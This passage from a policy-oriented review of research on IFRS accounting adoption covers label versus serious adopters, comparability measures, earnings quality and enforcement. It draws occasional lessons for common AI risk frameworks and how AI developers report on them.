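The researchers then compared what happened to the companies' shares. They measured liquidity by the gap between buying and selling prices and by how far a trade moved the price. They estimated the cost of capital from share prices and profit forecasts. If analysts expect a company to earn €8 a share every year and the share costs €100, investors seem to accept a return of 8 percent. If the price rises to €114 and the forecast stays the same, they seem to accept 7 percent. This estimate is only as good as the forecasts, which can change when a company changes its accounting. The researchers also used Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value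 of its assets.

On average, voluntary adoption made no noticeable difference to liquidity or the cost of capital, compared with companies that kept local GAAP and with the adopters' own earlier record. But serious adopters gained liquidity and their cost of capital fell, while label adopters saw no such improvement. Tobin's Q also rose for serious adopters.

Daske and colleagues found a similar split among companies that were required by law to adopt IFRS. These companies could still choose how much effort to put into it, so requiring a standard does not ensure that every company takes it seriously.

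CFA Institute's *Early Adopters of IFRS Signal Commitment to Quality Financial Reporting* (2017), a summary of another study by one of its researchers, reports that the benefits in 16 countries went mainly to companies that adopted IFRS before the deadline. Investors may have taken an early switch as a sign of commitment, which a company that waited until the law required it could not give. This is somewhat at odds with the finding that voluntary adopters gained nothing on average, but both results suggest that the reason for adopting matters.

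### How an average of zero can hide a gain

Suppose 100 companies switch to IFRS, half of them serious adopters and half label adopters. Before the switch, the gap between the buying and selling price of their shares is 4 percent. The table shows the gap after the switch, excluding changes that also affected other companies.

| | Companies | Gap before | Gap after | Change, in percentage points |
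|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious adopters | 50 | 4.0% | 3.7% | −0.3 |
| Label adopters | 50 | 4.0% | 4.3% | +0.3 |
| All adopters | 100 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0 |

The bottom row shows no overall change because investors became more confident about half of the companies and less confident about the other half. Shares in the label adopters might become harder to trade because, as Daske suggested, local investors now face unfamiliar accounts without getting better information.

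The average change can also seem to be zero when nobody loses. Suppose half the companies are serious adopters, and the gap falls by 0.4 points for them and stays the same for label adopters. The true average change is −0.2 points. If share prices are so noisy that researchers can't distinguish an average change of less than 0.25 points from chance, they will report no effect. Looking at the serious adopters alone halves the number of companies, which raises that threshold to about 0.35 points, but their 0.4-point change is large enough to detect.

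### Did the standard help the serious adopters?

The evidence doesn't establish that IFRS itself benefits companies that adopt it seriously, because of how the researchers identified these companies. A company could enter this group because it had grown, sold more abroad, spread its ownership more widely or attracted more analysts. Such changes can make shares easier to trade under any accounting rules, so the company may have been improving anyway when it adopted IFRS.

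To isolate the standard's effect, researchers would need to compare serious adopters with companies that became just as open but kept their local rules instead of adopting IFRS. In the table, the gap fell by 0.3 points for serious adopters. If it fell by 0.6 points at the companies that kept local rules, the standard reduced the serious adopters' improvement by 0.3 points. If it fell by only 0.1 points at those companies, the standard added 0.2 points. The difference between serious and label adopters is 0.6 points in both cases, so that difference alone cannot show whether the standard helped or hurt.

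A legal mandate doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't determine which companies grow, find foreign customers or gain new shareholders in the years around the deadline. A company that was already going through such changes in 2005 would count as a serious adopter even though it had no choice about the standard.

The results do not rule out a reasonable argument that the standard did help. A company that promises openness under loose local rules can quietly break its promise a few years later, but if it has adopted stricter international rules, it would have to go back on a public decision. IFRS could therefore make a sincere promise more believable, even though it does nothing for an insincere one.

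Adopting the standard may itself make a company look like a serious adopter. De George and colleagues cite a study by Bae, Tan and Welker, which found that analysts who knew the international standards were more likely to start following a company after it adopted them voluntarily. The number of analysts was one of the measures used to separate serious adopters from label adopters, so a company that changed only its accounting rules could have attracted a few analysts and been classed as serious.

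The method also cannot measure how common label adoption is. Dividing companies at the median puts about half in each group, even if nearly all or hardly any were serious. So the study is not evidence that half of all companies adopted IFRS in name only.

Christian Leuz, who co-wrote *Adopting a Label*, argued in a 2015 presentation, *Opportunities and Challenges for Evidence-Informed Standard Setting and Regulation* (Leuz 2015), that studies generally cannot attribute the effects they observe to IFRS itself, partly because some countries tightened enforcement at the same time. He thought more studies would not help much, since they tend to share the same weakness. He compared the problem to asking whether wine is good for your health. If people who drink a little wine also tend to be richer, a hundred surveys of wine drinkers will all be biased in the same way.

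Leuz recommended that regulators plan for evaluation when they introduce a rule. They could phase it in company by company, ideally in an arbitrary order. One American rule for small publicly traded companies took effect in order of ticker symbol, the short code that identifies a share. Since a company's place in the alphabet has little to do with its honesty, the companies not yet covered make a good comparison group. Leuz acknowledged that arbitrary treatment raises concerns about fairness.

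The best-supported conclusion is therefore that a company gains little from declaring a new standard if its incentives and behaviour stay the same. Daske and colleagues similarly warned that the effects around adoption also reflect changes in incentives and in companies' wider reporting strategies, "and not just the standards."

### How outsiders read a label

Investors could learn more from a label if they knew exactly what a company had to do to earn it. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) presents a mathematical model of what happens when they don't. The model was designed for environmental labels on consumer products, but it applies to any pass-or-fail certificate when buyers are unsure how hard it is to earn. A buyer who sees such a label has to judge both how good the product is and how demanding the label is.

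In a simple version of the model, quality runs from 0 to 1 and every value is equally likely. A buyer who knows nothing about a product should guess 0.5, and the average squared error of that guess is 1/12. Suppose every product above a certain quality now carries a label. If the buyer knows the required quality, the error falls by half, to 1/24, on average across all possible standards. If the buyer has no idea what the standard is, the error falls by only a third, to 1/18.

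The loss arises because the buyer has to treat strict and lax labels alike. If the buyer knows that a label requires a quality of at least 0.8, the expected quality of a labelled product is 0.9, compared with 0.6 if the label requires only 0.2. A buyer who can't tell which standard applies should guess about 0.67 either way, which undervalues products with the strict label and overvalues those with the lax one.

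A bad reputation also makes a label less useful to some of the companies that most need one. When a product with a bad reputation carries a label, buyers tend to conclude that the label is easy to get. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the "Groucho effect", after Groucho Marx's joke that he did not want to join any club that would have him as a member. For example, a low-emission label on a large sports utility vehicle may lower a buyer's opinion of the label more than it raises their opinion of the car. A company with a poor record therefore gains little from certification even if it has really improved, and companies with good reputations have a reason to avoid labels that disreputable ones have adopted.

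Having more labels, with easy ones for average products and hard ones for excellent products, can help if buyers know which labels are hard. If they don't, a label shows only that the product met the easiest standard. Suppose there are ten labels, each with its own unknown standard, and a product needs to meet only one standard to be labelled. About 91 percent of products would then qualify, and their expected quality would be about 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected of a product the buyer knows nothing about.

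This also weakens the incentive to get certified. If buyers don't expect to see a label, showing one raises their estimate of a product's quality by about 0.17 when there is one uncertain label, but by only about 0.04 when there are ten. Because certification costs money, even companies with excellent products may decide against it. Harbaugh and colleagues show that as the number of uncertain labels grows, the information labels carry falls towards zero.

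The model in *Label Confusion* gives one of the better arguments for harmonization. Reducing the number of labels, or agreeing on what they mean, would make each remaining label more informative and so more worthwhile to earn. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon counted 363 environmental labelling schemes, of which non-governmental organizations ran 209, industry groups 59, governments 53 and for-profit companies 42. Few shoppers could know what each of them required. An earlier draft of the paper (2010) mentions Canada's decision to enforce a single definition of "organic", which a trade association called "a consumer's dream". It also notes that companies that cannot meet a clear standard might object, because they may benefit from the confusion.

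For a common name to help buyers, they need to know what it requires. The draft gives the example of Energy Star, an American label for energy-saving products. In 2010, 89 percent of televisions qualified, but only 11 percent of light fixtures did. A shopper who saw the label on both could easily assume it meant the same thing.

The model fits ordinary shoppers better than professional investors, who have the money and motivation to study what a standard requires. It also takes product quality as given, so it describes how labels inform buyers, not whether labels lead companies to make better products.

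More importantly, Harbaugh and colleagues assume that no company can display a label it hasn't earned, which isn't true of IFRS. Investors can read the standard, but they can't easily see how honestly a company has applied it. Suppose half of the companies that declare IFRS produce accounts that score 0.8 for quality, and the other half produce accounts that score 0.4. An investor who can't tell them apart should value them all at 0.6, which gives serious adopters too little credit and label adopters too much. Replacing ten standards with one would not fix this, because investors would still be uncertain how honestly each company applies the standard.

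If AI developers behave as these companies did, adopting a common risk framework will be associated with safer practice mainly at developers that have other reasons to improve. In that case, a developer's statement that it follows the framework will, by itself, be weak evidence that its practice is safer.

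## Whether common standards made accounts more comparable and more reliable

EU legislators required IFRS to make accounts both more transparent and more comparable, but a common standard could achieve one without the other. If two companies use the same flattering method, an investor can easily compare their figures but shouldn't trust them. Companies may also report honestly but use different methods, so that an investor has to adjust their figures before comparing them. Researchers have mostly tested comparability and reliability separately.

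### How to measure comparability

One way to measure comparability is to check which accounting methods companies use, for example by counting how many treat development spending as an immediate cost. The researcher then has to decide which methods matter and how much weight to give each. Companies that use different methods may also report the same figures. For example, a shop will report the same profit whether it values the goods it sells at the oldest or the newest prices it paid, as long as prices and stock levels don't change.

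De Franco, Kothari and Verdi (2011), in *The Benefits of Financial Statement Comparability*, therefore looked at results instead of methods. They treated a company's accounting as a function that turns events into reported figures. Two companies have comparable accounting if they would report similar figures after the same events. Since no two companies go through exactly the same events, the researchers estimated what each would have reported:

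1. For each company, they collected 16 quarters of earnings and share returns. Earnings are the quarter's profit divided by the company's market value at the start of the quarter. The share return stands in for everything that happened to the business. They then fitted a line, E = a + b × R, where E is earnings and R is the return. The number b shows how strongly a change in the share price appears in the same quarter's profit.
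2. They took the returns that one of the companies actually had and put them through both companies' lines.
3. They averaged the absolute gaps between the two sets of predicted earnings and put a minus sign in front. A higher score therefore means more comparable accounts, and the best possible score is zero.

Suppose company A's line is E = 0.02 + 0.10R and company B's is E = 0.01 + 0.30R. B then adopts the standards A uses, and its line becomes E = 0.015 + 0.15R. The table uses four quarters instead of 16.

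| Return | A's earnings | B's earnings before | Gap before | B's earnings after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 0.010 | −0.020 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| 0% | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Average | | | 0.020 | | 0.005 |

The score rises from −0.02 to −0.005. Before the change, if the share price fell 10 percent, B would report a loss and A a small profit. After it, B would break even, which is closer to A's result.

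Real companies are often further apart than this. De Franco and colleagues found a median gap of 2.7 percent of market value, and an average of 5.1 percent, between randomly chosen pairs of American companies in 2005. Banks were closer to other banks than to manufacturers, as they should be if the measure is sound. The researchers also read 1,000 reports by financial analysts to see which companies the analysts used as benchmarks. If a company's score was one standard deviation higher, the chance that an analyst would choose it rose from 50 to 55 percent. So the score matches analysts' choices, but only weakly.

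The measure is also rough. Share returns explained only 12 percent of the variation in a typical company's earnings, so each line is an uncertain estimate. And a perfect score of zero doesn't mean the accounts are informative. If A and B both reported earnings of 2 percent every quarter whatever happened, both lines would be E = 0.02 and the score would be zero, but investors would learn nothing from either company's accounts.

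The same idea could be applied to AI by having two developers that follow a common framework separately assess the risks of the same model. If one rated the model safe to release and the other did not, the framework would not have made their assessments comparable, even if their documents looked similar.

### A small average gain in comparability

Cascino and Gassen (2015), in *What drives the comparability effect of mandatory IFRS adoption?*, adapted this method to 9,848 listed companies in 29 countries, 14 of which had switched to IFRS. They compared 2001–2004 with 2005–2008 and left out companies that had adopted IFRS by choice. They also used a version based on cash flow instead of share returns, because share prices may respond to news faster in some countries than in others.

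They accounted for how much the rules had changed for each pair of countries. On a scale where 100 percent is the largest number of differences between any two countries' rules, British and German rules were 56 percent apart before the switch to IFRS and identical afterwards. The switch moved British rules slightly further from American ones, from 17 to 22 percent apart. If the text of a standard determines what companies report, comparability should have changed most where the rules changed most.

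Cascino and Gassen found only weak signs that switching to IFRS made accounts more comparable. They ranked pairs of companies by comparability on a scale from 0 to 100. Pairs affected by the switch had an average rank of 50.6 beforehand and gained 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Similar rules had made little difference before the switch either. In 2001–2004, having fairly similar rather than fairly different national rules raised comparability by only 2.3 points.

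One possible reason was that companies weren't following the new rules. To find out, the researchers checked the 2006 annual reports of 136 German and 153 Italian companies against 39 questions drawn from eight standards. Thirteen questions covered whether the company measured things as the standard required, and 26 covered whether it made the required disclosures. Most companies did well on measurement, but many left out required disclosures.

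Some of the breaches followed national habits. German companies tended to treat development spending as an immediate cost even where IFRS required them to record it as an asset. They also tended to leave the market value of derivatives off the balance sheet. Both choices fit a German preference for recording items at their original cost.

Compliance with the disclosure rules also varied with a company's auditor, ownership and location. In Italy, clients of the four leading audit firms scored about 24 percentage points higher than other companies, though companies that intend to comply may be more likely to hire those auditors. State ownership was associated with better compliance in Germany and worse compliance in Italy. Companies in southern Italy, which is poorer than the north, disclosed less than northern ones. Eastern Germany was also poorer than western Germany, but its companies disclosed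 no less, so Cascino and Gassen concluded that poverty did not explain the Italian gap. They thought southern Italian businesses had less use for published accounts because they had long relied on personal relationships to pass on information.

They then returned to the larger sample and scored each company's incentive to comply, based on its auditor, its board's independence and whether the state owned part of it. Where both companies in a pair had above-median incentives, comparability rose by a sizeable 6.5 points, from an average rank of 56.1. These companies were already easier to compare than most, so the switch widened the gap between them and the rest. Gains were also larger in countries with strict enforcement, although the researchers couldn't separate the effect of enforcement from that of other national differences.

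The switch may have made some comparisons harder. The EU mandate did not cover unlisted companies, and many of them continued to use local GAAP. Comparability between listed and unlisted companies in the same country fell by about 5 points, a change only just distinguishable from chance. Before 2005, a listed German manufacturer was easier to compare with an unlisted German rival than with an unlisted company abroad, but afterwards it was not. This might matter to a bank that lends mainly to local manufacturers, though not to an investment fund that buys shares all over Europe.

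AI rules that apply only to the most capable models could have a similar effect, making it easier for a regulator to compare the largest developers with one another but harder to compare them with smaller developers in its own country.

### Why other researchers found larger gains

Yip and Young (2012), in *Does mandatory IFRS adoption improve information comparability?*, studied 17 European countries and reached a more favourable conclusion. After IFRS became mandatory, the accounts of companies in the same industry but different countries became more alike, while those of companies in different industries did not. The second result matters because a standard that pushed every company towards the same figures would make accounts more uniform but less useful.

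The studies disagree partly because they didn't all have a comparison group of companies that hadn't switched standards. One of Yip and Young's three measures was information transfer. When a French carmaker announces unexpectedly high profits, shares in a German carmaker may move too, and they should move more if investors can use French accounts as a guide to German companies. Yip and Young found more information transfer after 2005, but they had no comparison group, so the increase may have come from share markets becoming more closely connected anyway. Cascino and Gassen ran a similar test with a comparison group and found no clear increase.

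Wang (2014) used a comparison group and still found a gain. According to De George and colleagues, she measured how share prices of companies in other countries responded to 575 profit announcements by global industry leaders. After 2005, share prices of companies that had been forced to switch to IFRS responded more strongly to announcements by leaders that already used IFRS by choice. Share prices of companies that hadn't switched showed no such change. But sharing a standard made a significant difference only when the leader came from a country with strict enforcement and strong reasons to report well.

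De George and colleagues also explain how information transfer could rise without a gain in comparability. Suppose French and German accounts both contained little that interested shareholders, and only France switched to IFRS. French accounts might become more useful to investors, who would then react more to French announcements when pricing German shares, even though the two countries' accounts had become less alike.

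Brochet, Jagolinzer and Riedl tried to avoid this problem by studying Britain. British rules already resembled IFRS, so the switch changed the information in British accounts relatively little, but it made foreign accounts easier to compare with them. Among 663 British companies, directors and other insiders made smaller abnormal profits from buying their own company's shares after the switch. The researchers inferred that insiders' information advantage had shrunk because outsiders could now learn about British companies from foreign companies' accounts. That is plausible, but the EU was also tightening its insider trading laws at the time, which could have had the same effect.

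Barth, Landsman, Lang and Williams (2012) found that companies that adopted IFRS became more comparable with American companies that used US GAAP, especially if they came from countries with stricter enforcement. This is useful to American investors, but it doesn't show that French and German companies became more comparable with each other. Some of the gain may also have come from changes to US GAAP, which was moving towards IFRS.

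At least one study found that comparability fell. Lang, Maffett and Owens (2010), as summarized by De George and colleagues, compared adopters with non-adopters. After the switch, the profits of companies in different countries rose and fell together more than before, but their scores on De Franco's measure got worse. This is possible because earnings can move in the same direction by different amounts. In the table above, A's and B's predicted earnings rise together even before B changes its standards, but B's move three times as much as A's, so an investor who treated the two figures as equivalent would be misled.

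Findings also depend on which years researchers study. Liao, Sellhorn and Skaife found that French and German accounts were comparable in the first year of IFRS and became less so over the next two years. They suggested that companies had restated their figures in much the same way at first, and that managers in each country then used the standards' flexibility to suit local incentives.

In *Meta-analysis of the Impact of Adoption of IFRS on Financial Reporting Comparability*, Opare, Houqe and Van Zijl (2020) tried to settle such disagreements by statistically pooling results from 56 studies, which covered comparability, share trading and the cost of capital. They converted each result into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where zero means no relationship once other factors are taken into account. The average for comparability was 0.025 overall and 0.039 for companies that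 had to adopt IFRS.

These averages are too far from zero to be chance, but they are tiny. A correlation of 0.039, squared, accounts for about 0.15 percent of the variation. The true effect may be larger, because measures as rough as De Franco's weaken any correlation. Still, the pooled results fit a slight average gain better than a large one.

The averages also conceal large differences between measures:

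| How researchers measured comparability | Average correlation with mandatory adoption |
|---|---|
| How cash flow relates to accruals | 0.080 |
| All measures together | 0.039 |
| Whether companies choose the same accounting policies | −0.286 |

The most negative figure comes from Kvaal and Nobes, who read early IFRS reports from Australia and four European countries and found that companies' choices still followed national patterns. This is good evidence that national habits persisted after the switch, but it doesn't show that the switch made policies less uniform, because they did not look at earlier reports.

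Differences in measures and methods explained 82 percent of the variation in the comparability results. Opare and colleagues also had to leave Barth and her co-authors' 2012 paper, one of the best-known favourable results, out of the pool because it marked statistical significance only with asterisks. Only six of the 56 studies used data from after 2010, and the IASB has since replaced its standards on leases, revenue and financial instruments. The evidence is therefore mostly about the 2005 switch to IFRS, not IFRS as companies apply it now.

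These measures concern numbers, but annual reports also contain a lot of prose. Lang and Stice-Lawrence used software to compare the wording of 87,608 annual reports from 40 countries. De George and colleagues say the study found that reports under IFRS were longer, contained less boilerplate and resembled one another more than reports under other rules. This is encouraging for AI risk reports, which are mostly prose, because it suggests that documents can become more alike without repeating the same boilerplate. However, the method only works for reports in English, and counting words can't show whether a report is true.

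### The euro and IFRS

Ball argued that common standards can't do much while companies in different countries have different incentives. If so, accounts should become more alike when incentives converge, even if the standards stay the same. *Are Reporting Incentives and Accounting Standards Substitutes or Complements* (Jayaraman and Verdi, 2014) used the introduction of the euro to test this.

Eleven EU countries adopted the euro in 1999, six years before IFRS became compulsory. A company that had borrowed from a local bank could now raise money more easily from investors across the eurozone, who would never meet its managers and had to rely on its accounts. The study compared these eleven countries with four EU countries that kept their own currencies, using data from 1994 to 2007 and a version of De Franco's measure.

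Before the euro, the same events would have led an industry to report earnings that differed between two member countries by about 8 percent of equity. After 1999, this gap shrank by 1.55 percentage points relative to the countries outside the euro. After the switch to IFRS, it shrank by another 1.23 points among euro members but did not change among the other countries.

IFRS seems to have worked only where incentives had already converged. If common standards could make up for weak incentives, countries outside the euro should have benefited most from IFRS, because they had more room to improve. Euro members' accounts also became more alike before those countries adopted common standards, and the euro's effect was slightly larger than that of IFRS.

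Jayaraman and Verdi found that the gains were concentrated between countries whose companies had attracted more foreign portfolio investors, who hold small stakes and depend on published accounts. Growth in direct investment made no difference, probably because investors with large stakes can ask managers for information. Growth in trade made little difference, so the gains do not seem to have come only from the economies becoming more alike.

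The comparison group had only four countries, and they differed from euro members in other ways. The researchers got similar results when they allowed for differences in local rules and enforcement, but they couldn't rule out every alternative explanation. If the same pattern holds in AI, a common framework will have the most effect where developers already answer to similar outsiders, such as customers or insurers who refuse to deal with them without good evidence of safety.

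### Signs of unreliable profits

Reporting quality is how faithfully the reported figures show a company's real condition. Outsiders can't see that condition directly, so researchers look for signs of distortion. One sign is earnings smoothing, which means holding back profit in good years and releasing it in bad ones. A manager can do this by changing an estimate, such as the share of customers who will never pay their bills. Raising the estimate in a good year reduces that year's profit, and lowering it in a bad year adds to profit then.

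The table shows two ways in which a company might report the same four years, in millions of euros.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 10 | −6 | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| Profit with little smoothing | 9 | −4 | 12 | 3 | 20 |
| Profit with heavy smoothing | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 20 |

The total is the same, but someone who sees only the heavily smoothed profit won't know that the company had a terrible second year. A common test for smoothing divides the standard deviation of profit by the standard deviation of cash flow. The ratio is about 0.8 with little smoothing and 0.2 with heavy smoothing.

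Honest accounting also smooths cash flow, so a low ratio does not prove manipulation. A company that pays three years' rent in advance should spread the cost over all three years. Researchers therefore learn more by comparing how the ratio changes in similar companies than by looking at one company.

Another sign of unreliable accounts is delay in recognizing losses, which Ball, Robin and Wu looked for in four Asian countries. While managers spread a loss over several years, anyone who buys the company's shares pays too much, because the accounts don't yet show the whole loss. Bad news matters more here than good news, which managers usually have little reason to hide.

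### Volunteers improved more than companies that had to switch

Two of the main studies of reporting quality reached opposite conclusions, and De George and colleagues describe both. Barth, Landsman and Lang (2008) compared 327 companies in 21 countries that had adopted international standards, largely by choice, with similar companies that had not. Before adoption, the two groups reported about equally well. Afterwards, the adopters managed their earnings less, recognized losses sooner and reported figures more closely related to their share prices.

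Ahmed, Neel and Wang (2013) studied companies in 20 countries that had to switch to common accounting standards in 2005 and compared them with similar companies elsewhere that did not. The adopters smoothed their earnings more, recognized losses later and reported more profit that they had not yet received in cash. They were no more or less likely than the others to adjust their figures to hit a profit target.

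Differences in who adopted the standards probably explain much of this disagreement. Christensen, Lee, Walker and Zeng repeated the 2008 tests in Germany, where companies could adopt international standards by choice from 1998 and had to from 2005. Companies that switched by choice improved on all three signs of quality, while those that waited until the law required it hardly improved, even though both groups were in the same country and used the same standards. This fits the distinction between serious and label adopters, since a company that chooses to switch usually has some reason to be more open.

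Selection explains why companies that were forced to switch didn't improve, but not why their reporting got worse in the study by Ahmed and his co-authors. They argued that figures under IFRS are easier to manipulate. Surprisingly, the decline was mainly in countries with relatively strong enforcement. This may be because inspectors can prove a breach of a precise rule more easily than they can prove that an estimate is too optimistic. If so, countries that had enforced precise local rules well had the most to lose by switching to standards that rely more on judgment. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

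Hung and Subramanyam came closest to isolating the effect of the standards' text. German companies had to publish accounts under both German and international rules in the year they switched, so the researchers could compare two sets of figures for the same company, managers and events. Among 80 companies that switched between 1998 and 2002, the international rules gave higher figures for assets and equity. But profits and equity were no more closely related to share prices under the international rules than under the German ones, and they didn't reflect changes in the business any sooner. The comparison covers only one year for each company, so it can't show whether managers later learned to use the new standards better.

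The evidence from investors' reactions is more favourable. Landsman, Maydew and Thornock examined 21,703 profit announcements from 2002 to 2007. Trading and price movements in response to announcements increased in countries that began requiring IFRS, relative to countries that kept their own rules. The obvious interpretation is that the announcements contained more news. De George and colleagues point out that trading could also have increased because some well-informed investors were exploiting figures that had become easier to manipulate. Managers had also begun to publish more profit forecasts around the time of the switch, and investors may have been reacting partly to those.

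In a summary of their review published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2016), De George, Li and Shivakumar concluded that mandatory adoption had strengthened the link between accounts and share prices, but had also led to more smoothing of profits and slower recognition of losses. These findings are compatible because, if investors expect a bad year to be temporary, smoothing it away may bring reported profit more in line with what they think the company is worth. Smoothing could also hide a decline that turns out to be permanent.

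Later reviews haven't settled the question. *Review of IFRS consequences in Europe* (O Cualain and Tawiah) concluded that the effects depend on how each country enforces the standards. *Comprehensive Review of IFRS Research* (Viana and Lourenço, 2025) used software to sort 1,041 articles by topic and found no consensus on the main effects of adoption. It described the evidence on earnings quality as mixed, with profits becoming easier to predict but managers also using more discretion. Sorting articles by topic doesn't combine their results, so the review can't show which side has the better evidence.

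Viana and Lourenço also note that some managers change the business itself when they can't easily change the accounts. For example, a manager who can't adjust an estimate may postpone repairs to reach this year's profit target. The accounts would then be accurate, but the company would be worse off.

### Losses for lenders

Whether accounts have improved also depends on who is reading them. A shareholder wants to know what a company is likely to earn, while a bank that has made a long-term loan may care more about what it could recover if the company failed. Banks also write accounting figures into their contracts, and De George and colleagues cite research by Ball, Li and Shivakumar suggesting that IFRS made the figures less useful for this purpose.

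One reason is that IFRS makes more use of fair value, which means recording some assets at their current market price instead of what they cost. Suppose a company's loan contract says that its debt may not exceed three times its profit. With debts of €50 million and a profit of €20 million, its ratio is 2.5. If the market price of a building it rents out falls by €5 million and the company has to deduct this from profit, the ratio rises to 3.3. The company has broken its contract, although its tenants are still paying the same rent and it is just as able to repay the loan. Shareholders may find it useful to know that the building has lost value, but the ratio has become a less reliable warning of trouble for the bank.

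The effect of IFRS on interest rates may have depended on the type of lender. According to Opare and colleagues, Chen and co-authors found that interest rates on bank loans in 31 countries rose by 0.1 percentage points for companies that had to adopt IFRS, relative to other companies. Florou and Kosi found that the cost of bank loans barely changed in the EU, while interest rates on publicly traded bonds fell. Buyers of these bonds, like shareholders, rely mainly on published accounts. When Opare and colleagues pooled the studies of debt, they found no clear effect of mandatory adoption.

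AI risk reports will have several kinds of reader too. A hospital choosing diagnostic software needs to know how often it makes mistakes with patients like its own. A regulator worried about biological weapons needs to know how a model could help someone make them. If developers agree on a common report that suits the regulator, it may leave out information the hospital used to get.

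## Separating the effect of standards from the effect of enforcement

Some countries tightened their checks on company accounts when they switched to IFRS, so gains in share trading around that time may not have come from the standards. Researchers have tried to measure the effects of the standards and the tighter checks separately.

### Early gains and a warning

Daske, Hail and colleagues, who later wrote *Adopting a Label*, published one of the first large studies of the switch, *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (2008). It compared more than 3,100 companies in 26 countries that had to adopt IFRS with companies that did not yet use it. For the companies that switched, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 0.12 percentage points, or about 6 percent of its earlier median. Total trading costs fell by about 3 percent. The cost of capital rose in the year of the switch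 but fell by 0.26 percentage points when the researchers measured the effect a year earlier, perhaps because investors had anticipated the change.

These benefits appeared only in countries with strict enforcement and good incentives for companies to be open. Shares also became easier to trade in companies that had already adopted IFRS by choice, and these companies generally gained more than those forced to switch. The mandate hardly changed the voluntary adopters' accounting, so new standards can't directly explain their gain. The pattern across countries therefore does not by itself show that IFRS works wherever it is enforced.

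Daske and colleagues considered three other explanations. The volunteers' accounts might have become more useful because investors could now compare them with other companies', but the researchers found no statistical support for this. The volunteers could also no longer return to local rules, which could have made their commitment more convincing. Finally, governments might have tightened enforcement for every company. The researchers therefore warned against crediting the gains "solely or even primarily" to the mandate.

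### Four explanations and a record of enforcement

Two members of the team, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz, later worked with Hans Christensen to find out where the gains had come from. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, set out four possibilities:

1. IFRS made shares easier to trade.
2. IFRS helped, but only in countries with strong legal systems.
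3. Some countries tightened enforcement to support IFRS, and the package as a whole made the difference.
4. The gains had nothing to do with company accounts and came from other new laws or economic events.

To test these, the researchers needed to know when each country had changed its enforcement. They surveyed securities regulators and accounting experts at PwC, checked the answers against public documents, and compiled a record for 56 countries from 2001 to 2009. They found that 16 countries had made a substantive change. Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK made theirs at the same time as they adopted IFRS. (Norway is outside the EU but follows its rules on capital markets.) Iceland also did both at once, but the researchers lacked data on its share market before 2007.

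The main change was that inspectors began to choose which accounts to examine. Britain's review panel had acted only on complaints and other cases brought to it. It began looking for problems itself in 2004, and by April 2005 it had more money and power and was selecting some companies by risk and others at random. It reviewed 200 to 300 reports a year. A new German panel examined about 130 companies in each of its first two years, roughly one in seven listed companies, and found errors in about a third of those it examined. It disclosed the errors, and share prices reacted.

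The record is weak because only about 30 percent of the regulators outside the EU replied, and because the researchers had to judge which changes were substantive. For example, they did not count Denmark's new enforcement body, because Denmark was already reviewing accounts before 2005. Their results were similar when they did count it.

### Where shares became easier to trade

Christensen and colleagues tracked share trading each quarter in 35 IFRS countries and 21 others. They measured the gap between buying and selling prices, and also liquidity more broadly, using a measure that combines this gap with how often a share's price stays the same all day, how far a trade moves the price, and an estimate of total trading costs.

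They used the fact that companies close their books at different times of year. Suppose one German company closes its books in December and another in June. The December company has IFRS accounts from early 2006, but the June company has them only from the second half of the year. If a new law on insider trading takes effect in January 2006, it affects both companies at once. If the price gap then falls by 0.6 percentage points for the December company and 0.2 points for the June company, the shared 0.2 points could come from the law, and the other 0.4 points probably come from a change in financial reporting.

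This comparison rules out many coincidences. But it can't separate the effect of the standards from the effect of the inspectors, because the new inspectors in these countries generally started with the first IFRS accounts.

The researchers found no reliable gain in liquidity from mandatory IFRS across all the countries together. They did find a gain in the EU, and it remained when they accounted for five other EU laws and when they compared companies only within the same country and quarter. Other laws and economic events were therefore unlikely to have caused it.

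In the EU, liquidity improved only in the five countries that had also changed their enforcement, by 18 to 23 percent on the combined measure. The researchers estimated that this saved investors in the median company between $110,000 and $290,000 a year in trading costs. They did not estimate what the new standards or inspections cost, so the study can't show whether the changes were worthwhile overall.

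In the other EU countries, the estimated gain on the combined measure was about 4 percent with one method and 7 percent with the other, and either could be due to chance. Outside the EU, the estimates were close to zero. The result for the other EU countries is weaker evidence against IFRS than the result for the rest of the world, because a modest gain there could have gone undetected.

Among the five countries, those whose old rules differed most from IFRS generally gained least, although five is too few to establish a pattern. If the text of the standards had been the main cause, these countries should have gained most.

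The researchers then tested whether IFRS had made shares easier to trade in countries with good regulators, regardless of whether enforcement had just changed. They used an index of how well governments design and carry out regulation. Well-regulated EU countries that hadn't changed their enforcement showed a reliable gain, of about 10 percent, in only one of four estimates. That estimate shrank when the researchers excluded Denmark, so it may partly reflect gradual improvements in enforcement that they hadn't counted. Well-regulated countries outside the EU had no reliable gain. Australia's enforcement system was similar to Britain's, but its shares did not become noticeably easier to trade after it adopted IFRS.

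These results challenge the common view, which O Cualain and Tawiah took in a later review, that IFRS works as long as countries enforce it well. Their review found that IFRS had larger effects, both good and bad, in Britain and Germany, where enforcement was strong, than in Spain and Italy, where it was weak. But Britain and Germany had also just changed their enforcement, so the comparison can't show whether IFRS needs strong enforcement or whether the change in enforcement caused most of the difference.

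### Companies and countries that changed only one thing

Companies that had already adopted IFRS by choice provide a better test, because enforcement changed while their accounting standards stayed mostly the same. Christensen and colleagues found that, in the five countries with new enforcement, liquidity improved by 20 to 21 percent for these companies and by 17 to 23 percent for companies switching to IFRS for the first time. That difference could easily be chance. In EU countries without new enforcement, companies that already used IFRS had no reliable gain in liquidity.

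This is also evidence against a large benefit from comparability. If companies that already used IFRS had gained because their rivals adopted it too, they should have gained throughout the EU.

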